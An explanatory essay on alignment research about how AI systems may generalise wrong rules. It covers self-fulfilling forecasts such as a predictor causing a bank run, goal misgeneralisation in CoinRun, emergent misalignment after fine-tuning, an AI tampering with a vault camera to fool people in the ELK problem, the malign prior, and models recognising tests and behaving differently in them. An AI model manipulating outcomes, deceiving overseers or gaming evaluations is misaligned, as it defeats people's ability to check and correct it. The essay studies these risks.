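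In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 story by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, a company builds a machine that learns only to make accurate predictions, and its staff discuss whether it could manipulate anyone. Such a machine could be unsafe even with no goal except accuracy, because predictions affect the world and one way to be accurate is to make predictions that bring themselves about. If training rewards accuracy after people have read the predictions, it may strengthen whatever in the machine produces such predictions, even if nobody intended it.

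A bank run shows how an accurate forecast could cause harm. Suppose that a forecast of 5 per cent keeps depositors calm and the bank then has a 5 per cent chance of failing, while a forecast of 99 per cent causes a run and the bank then has a 99 per cent chance of failing. Each forecast matches the probability it produces. Their expected Brier scores are 0.048 and 0.010, and lower is better, so a predictor optimised for this score would forecast 99 per cent and cause the run. In general, a forecast q that matches the resulting probability has an expected score of q(1 − q), which is lowest when the outcome is nearly certain, so the score favours forecasts that make the outcome easier to predict.

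How serious this is depends on how the predictor learns. If engineers train it on a fixed record of past events, no training step rewards it for influencing the future. Retraining may still lead it to a self-consistent forecast, as happened with the founder's forecaster, but does not select the one that scores best. The danger is greater if training compares many ways of predicting by their accuracy in use. Bengio and colleagues' rule against learning from the effects of released predictions is meant to exclude such training.

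Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed another remedy, the counterfactual oracle, in a paper on safe uses of question-answering AI. After the machine answers, a random device hides the answer from everyone in perhaps 1 per cent of cases. The engineers later compare the answer with the outcome, and train the machine on the result, only in those cases. The machine cannot improve its score by influencing readers, because nobody reads the answers that are scored. It scores best by predicting what will happen if its answer stays hidden. For the bank, it would probably predict a small chance of failure.

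The method is slow, since 100 questions yield only one scored answer, and the people who asked cannot use the hidden answers. The answers that people do read also become hard to check. If engineers repair a dam after reading that it will probably burst, its survival does not show whether the forecast was right. Hiding one machine's answer may not be enough, because people might ask a second machine the same question and act on its answer.

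Heitzig objects that the answer no longer describes the actual world once someone has read it. The founder's counterfactual oracle would give her 40 per cent, which would be correct only until she and her investors saw it, when the chance would fall to 31 per cent. Such an answer is useful to someone who wants a warning and intends to respond, such as the engineers at the dam, but less useful to someone who wants to know what will happen after everyone has heard the forecast.

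Heitzig suggests reporting a set of probabilities according to a rule fixed in advance, so that the machine never chooses between self-consistent forecasts. One version of the rule takes the smallest set that remains correct whichever part of it people act on. In the founder's case, this set contains 10 per cent but neither 80 nor 90, because the forecast starts at 40 per cent and moves down from there. Another version requires the set to include every self-consistent forecast, which gives her a range from 10 to 90 per cent. She can't tell from such a wide range whether to expect success, but she can see that the result depends heavily on what she and her investors believe.

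## What happens when a system extends the wrong rule to cases people cannot check?

The founder will eventually find out whether her company succeeded, but people often can't check an AI system's answers or actions even afterwards, because the task is too hard for them to judge. Developers therefore train the system on cases they can check and hope that it behaves as intended in the rest. This is a problem of induction, and it is part of what researchers call the alignment problem, the task of making AI systems do what their designers intend. Training can distinguish two rules only if they lead to different behaviour in the checked cases.

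In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that training can produce a system that pursues the wrong goal when two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere. The proof assumes that the training method may produce any system with perfect training performance. It doesn't establish how likely the wrong goal is, which depends on the learner's inductive bias.

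### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent by rewarding it only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agent could still get through levels, but it used that skill to reach the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from cases where an agent stops doing anything sensible in unfamiliar conditions.

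The agent often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference may come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, someone might have taken 59 per cent as a sign that the agent had partly learned the intended goal.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them throughout the level. But the designers could add these levels only because they already knew which two goals to distinguish.

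Exceptions may also be too rare to matter in ordinary training. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and lies away from the end in one level out of 10,000. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.001 points per level on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training the agent to reduce its largest expected shortfall in any one level, which here could be up to 10 points. The paper proves that an agent trained almost perfectly in this way avoids the problem, provided the training levels include the exceptions.

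Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The training data could not determine whether the goal was yellow things or lines. The agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of the mazes where it had a real choice. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in a similar maze game, so the preference evidently depends on details of the training.

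Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find one object, or one object and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Each agent's choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the pairs left out when calculating the scores. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even when the second stage did not reward them. Further training on the right goal may therefore leave part of an earlier, wrong one in place.

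### Old bird names and bad advice

Language models can also learn a much broader rule than their training examples require. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, published in December 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned a model to use nineteenth-century bird names that are now out of date. The model then often answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were still the nineteenth century. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Copies fine-tuned on modern bird names did not do this, so the effect came from the age of the names, not from training on birds.

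At least two rules fit the training examples: "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone in the nineteenth century would". The broader rule may be easy for a model to learn because its earlier training included a great deal of nineteenth-century writing. Similarly, GPT-3.5 could identify a hidden city as Paris because its earlier training had covered Paris. Testing the model only on birds would not reveal which rule it had learned.

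Betley and colleagues had earlier found a more harmful effect, called emergent misalignment, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model almost never did. Training on the same code had almost no such effect when the user in the examples asked for it for a computer security class, which suggests that the model had responded to what the examples implied about the writer's intentions.

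Later results vary widely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly among the largest. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models in which the rate stayed well under 1 per cent. In that study even the classroom control produced more misaligned answers than the original model, so the control is not as free of misalignment as it first seemed.

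Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a pattern in how far such behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned five models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on unsafe answers to questions in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers in others, such as home repairs. For each pair of domains, the two rates roughly followed

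Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that answers 50 per cent of medical questions unsafely would then answer 31 per cent of repair questions unsafely, and one with a rate of 90 per cent in medicine would have a rate of 61 per cent in repairs.

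Roughly the same line held across models and training settings. Lines fitted to four models predicted the fifth model's rates fairly well for unsafe answers (a median R² of 0.67) and very well for sycophantic ones, which flatter the user (0.94). Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along its line, so when the behaviour spread less, it was mainly because the model had learned less of it. The slope was lower when training changed only the last three layers of the network. From medicine to repairs, it was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

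*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports more encouraging results for shorter training. Stopping early avoided emergent misalignment in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of performance on the intended task. The two findings may be compatible, because Mukherjee and colleagues asked whether a model could learn unsafe answers in one domain without spreading them to others. A developer with an ordinary task may not care whether the model also learns the bad behaviour in its examples.

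Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the rival explanations rest on different models and data, so nobody can yet compare them directly. Even without an agreed explanation, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers, using a model's internal activity on those questions before fine-tuning. But they needed graded answers to find this relationship, and Mukherjee and colleagues needed graded answers in both domains to fit a line, so neither method can be calibrated directly on questions whose answers nobody can judge.

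### Wants and mistakes

One way to avoid teaching a system the wrong goal is to let it work out what people want by watching them. Suppose a man walks to the station for the same train every morning and misses it one day in five. An observer would probably say that he wants to catch the train but underestimates the walk. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat such an explanation as a pair. A reward function R describes what he wants, and a planner p turns his wants into actions, including any mistakes. The pair fits if

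p(R) = π

where π is his policy, which specifies what he would do in every situation. They assume that the observer already knows π completely, so watching him for longer would reveal nothing new. Many pairs still fit.

| What he wants | How he chooses his actions |
|---|---|
| To catch the train | Sensibly, except that he underestimates the walk |
| Nothing | By a fixed habit that ignores his wants |
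| To do exactly what he does | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing what he does | By always picking what he wants least |
| To miss the train | As in the top row, but as if he wanted the opposite |

The bottom row fits because two reversals cancel. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

A preference for short descriptions does not pick out the sensible explanation. Anyone can calculate the policy from a pair that fits it, so no such pair can be much shorter than the policy. The three middle rows come close to that minimum, because a short program can construct each of them from the policy. The top row must also specify which of the man's actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. If that takes 1,000 extra bits, a prior of 2^(−L) makes the top row 2^1,000 times less probable than the simplest alternatives. Observing his behaviour can't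 change these odds, because every row predicts it equally well. The bottom row is about as long as the top one, since it adds only the two reversals.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation needs much extra information. They point out that people disagree about what counts as a mistake, and philosophers and economists have failed to find a simple rule for it. They admit that someone could invent a programming language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. But they show that in any language that can express a few basic operations briefly, the unwanted explanations stay short.

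Their answer is to add assumptions about what people want or how they make mistakes. One common assumption is that people choose an action with probability proportional to e^v, where v is the action's value to them, so they make bad choices less often than good ones. This works when errors are random, but the man's error is systematic. An observer who relied on this assumption might conclude that he sometimes prefers to miss the train. Assuming that he usually knows what he wants, and says so, would rule out most of the entries in the table.

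People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. A capable system could learn from text to predict those judgements very accurately. But its designers would still have to give it a reason to treat the judgements as evidence of what the man wants, and not just as more human behaviour to predict.

### What is true and what people would believe

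A system may also have information that its users lack, and asking for it may not help. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, then carries out a series whose predicted video looks good to people. A video might look good because the diamond is safe, or because someone has tampered with the camera. To predict the video correctly in the second case, the AI must take the tampering into account. Its developers therefore train an extra component, the reporter, which uses the AI's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

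The developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two different reporters would get all of these right. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, uses the AI's internal calculations to report where the diamond is. The other, the human simulator, reports what a person would believe after watching the video. The two disagree only when the video would fool people, and the developers cannot train on those cases because they would label them wrongly.

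Labelling errors make the problem worse. Suppose people mislabel 10 of 10,000 training cases in a way that the simulator can predict, and each reporter assigns 99 per cent probability to its answer. The simulator then gains log₂(99), or about 6.6, bits of evidence over the translator on each mislabelled case, about 66 bits in all. Greater capability may not help. The simulator needs only a model of how people reason, while the translator has to connect human concepts to whatever concepts the AI uses. As the AI's picture of the world becomes more complicated, the translator may have to become longer, so a preference for short rules could favour the simulator.

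Paul Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for ways to train the translator, and its *ELK prize results* describe a proposal based on continuity. Suppose a thief blocks the camera with a screen that shows a picture of the diamond. Raising the screen takes a second the first time, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames of the video. Very little has changed since the ninth attempt, so the translator gives nearly the same answer. But the simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there", because a person could no longer see the screen go up. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for changing its answer a lot when the AI's internal state changes only a little.

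The center's counterexample is an AI that stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Adding "not" to one sentence barely changes the list, but it may mean that the diamond has been stolen. An honest reporter would then have to change its answer abruptly, so the penalty for abrupt changes could favour the simulator. The center received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32, but it had a counterexample for each main type of proposal. Because it looks for methods that work in the worst case, a counterexample shows that a method could fail for some conceivable AI, but not that it would fail for the networks people build.

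Friedl and colleagues have since proved a theorem about this problem. They define an honest answer as the one the system itself considers most probable. In one of their examples, a system is trained on an engineer's verdicts to judge whether computer code is correct. Suppose the engineer is right about all the training examples but would miss some subtle faults elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favour any one of the systems that perform perfectly, it may produce one that predicts the engineer's verdict instead of answering honestly. If the engineer also makes predictable mistakes during training, every system that performs perfectly will predict the verdict. They say the results also cover predictors without goals, such as Scientist AI. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns of a similar risk in language-model agents, since human feedback may reward work for looking correct.

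The theorem does not rule out methods that examine more than behaviour. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had neither property, so a network could classify it correctly by counting the brackets or by checking the nesting. All 270 networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on new strings of the same kind. On strings such as ")(", where the numbers match but the nesting is wrong, some networks consistently applied the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A third group classified these strings by the first bracket alone, a rule they did not use on the familiar strings.

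Li and colleagues could usually tell which networks would check nesting by looking only at their internal activity on familiar strings. In those networks, some components attended differently to brackets that broke the nesting rule. Surprisingly, switching off some of these components made the network follow the rule more, so they were a sign of the rule but did not carry it out. To establish that the sign was reliable, Li and colleagues had to compare it with the behavior of many networks on the unfamiliar strings.

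Researchers have looked for a similar sign of the truth in language models. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) describes the aim as finding patterns in a model's activations that point robustly to the truth. In one experiment, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever "Bob" appeared in the question. Simple probes of the models' internal activity still usually recovered the right answer, even for questions harder than those used to fit the probes. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the right answers to the harder questions too. If nobody knew them, a probe that tracked what people would believe would look just as good as one that tracked the truth.

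### Simulated beings and the ideal reasoner

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that even Solomonoff induction, which weighs every program by its length, might follow a rule that misleads it when the answer matters most. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, by Mark Xu, explains the argument in more detail. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might develop in some of them. These beings might realise that reasoners elsewhere use Solomonoff induction to make important decisions. They could work out what data such a reasoner has probably seen, predict what comes next, and write the prediction somewhere in their universe that is easy to specify. The programs the reasoner weighs include one that simulates this universe and reads the prediction. That program could predict correctly for years, until the beings inserted a false prediction to influence a decision in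 their favour.

The argument works only if this program is short enough to compete with an honest one. An honest program might also simulate a universe, in this case ours, and would then have to specify where in it the reasoner's camera is. Suppose this takes 200 bits, while the beings chose a place that takes only 150 bits to specify, and the programs are otherwise equally long. The beings' program then starts with odds of 2^50 to one in its favour, and keeps that lead as long as both programs make the same predictions. Solomonoff's limit on the total error does not rule out a disastrous prediction, because a single one adds at most 1 to the total.

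Cole Wyeth, who studies Solomonoff induction, used to reject the malign prior argument. He thought that if an ideal reasoner concludes that simulated beings may well control what it sees next, then perhaps we should believe this too, and there is no attack to worry about. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains why he no longer finds this objection fully convincing. The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different doubt in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The beings have far less computing power than a reasoner that can run every program, so nostalgebraist asks why they should be able to understand its predictions well enough to manipulate them. One reply is that methods of solving the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency, so the beings might reach the same predictions with much less computing.

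A reader of Wyeth's post suggested that the reasoner could protect itself by refusing to act as the beings want, which would leave them no reason to interfere. The objection is that the reasoner needs a model of its situation before it can decide what to refuse, and it gets that model from the same prior. None of these replies settles whether such beings would exist in short enough programs, or whether they would choose to interfere. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction to find out, and simulating a universe would take far more computation than any current network performs. The argument is therefore weak evidence of a danger from present systems, but it does show that a long record of correct predictions is poor evidence of how a predictor will behave on the predictions that matter, if it can distinguish them from the rest.

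### From tests to deployment

Companies usually test an AI system before they release it, and infer from the results how it will behave in use. If the tests were random draws from the cases the system will meet, the urn formula would apply. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the probability of a failure in the next case would be 1/10,002. But the formula applies only if the order of the cases makes no difference, and here all the tests come before release. A system that can tell tests from real use could follow one rule in the tests and another afterwards.

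A system that behaves well in every test may always behave well, or it may behave well only when it recognises a test. If a system of the second kind would recognise a proportion q of the tests and behave badly in all the others, each test passed provides log₂(1/q) bits of evidence for the first hypothesis over the second.

| Tests the system recognises | Evidence from each clean test | Clean tests needed for 10 bits |
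|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 10 |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 66 |
| 99% | 0.0145 bits | 690 |
| 100% | 0 bits | No number is enough |

In the bottom row, the evaluators are in the same position as the engineer who can only watch her two lights. The figures in the other rows are optimistic, because a system might behave badly in only a few of the cases it takes to be real. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves badly in 1 per cent of the tests it does not recognise, collecting 10 bits takes about 6,900 clean tests instead of 66.

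Language models can already recognise many tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked the test as the more likely test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it. A model could also behave differently without intending to deceive, if its training happened to reward caution mostly in tasks that look like tests.

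Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use. They can also keep checking a random sample of cases after release. If the system cannot tell which cases they will check, they can use the sample to draw conclusions about the unchecked cases from the same period, and the urn formula becomes reasonable again. But by then any harm in those cases has already happened, and the evaluators must still be able to recognise a bad answer. If the system misleads them about a diamond or a piece of code, they will count the case as a success.
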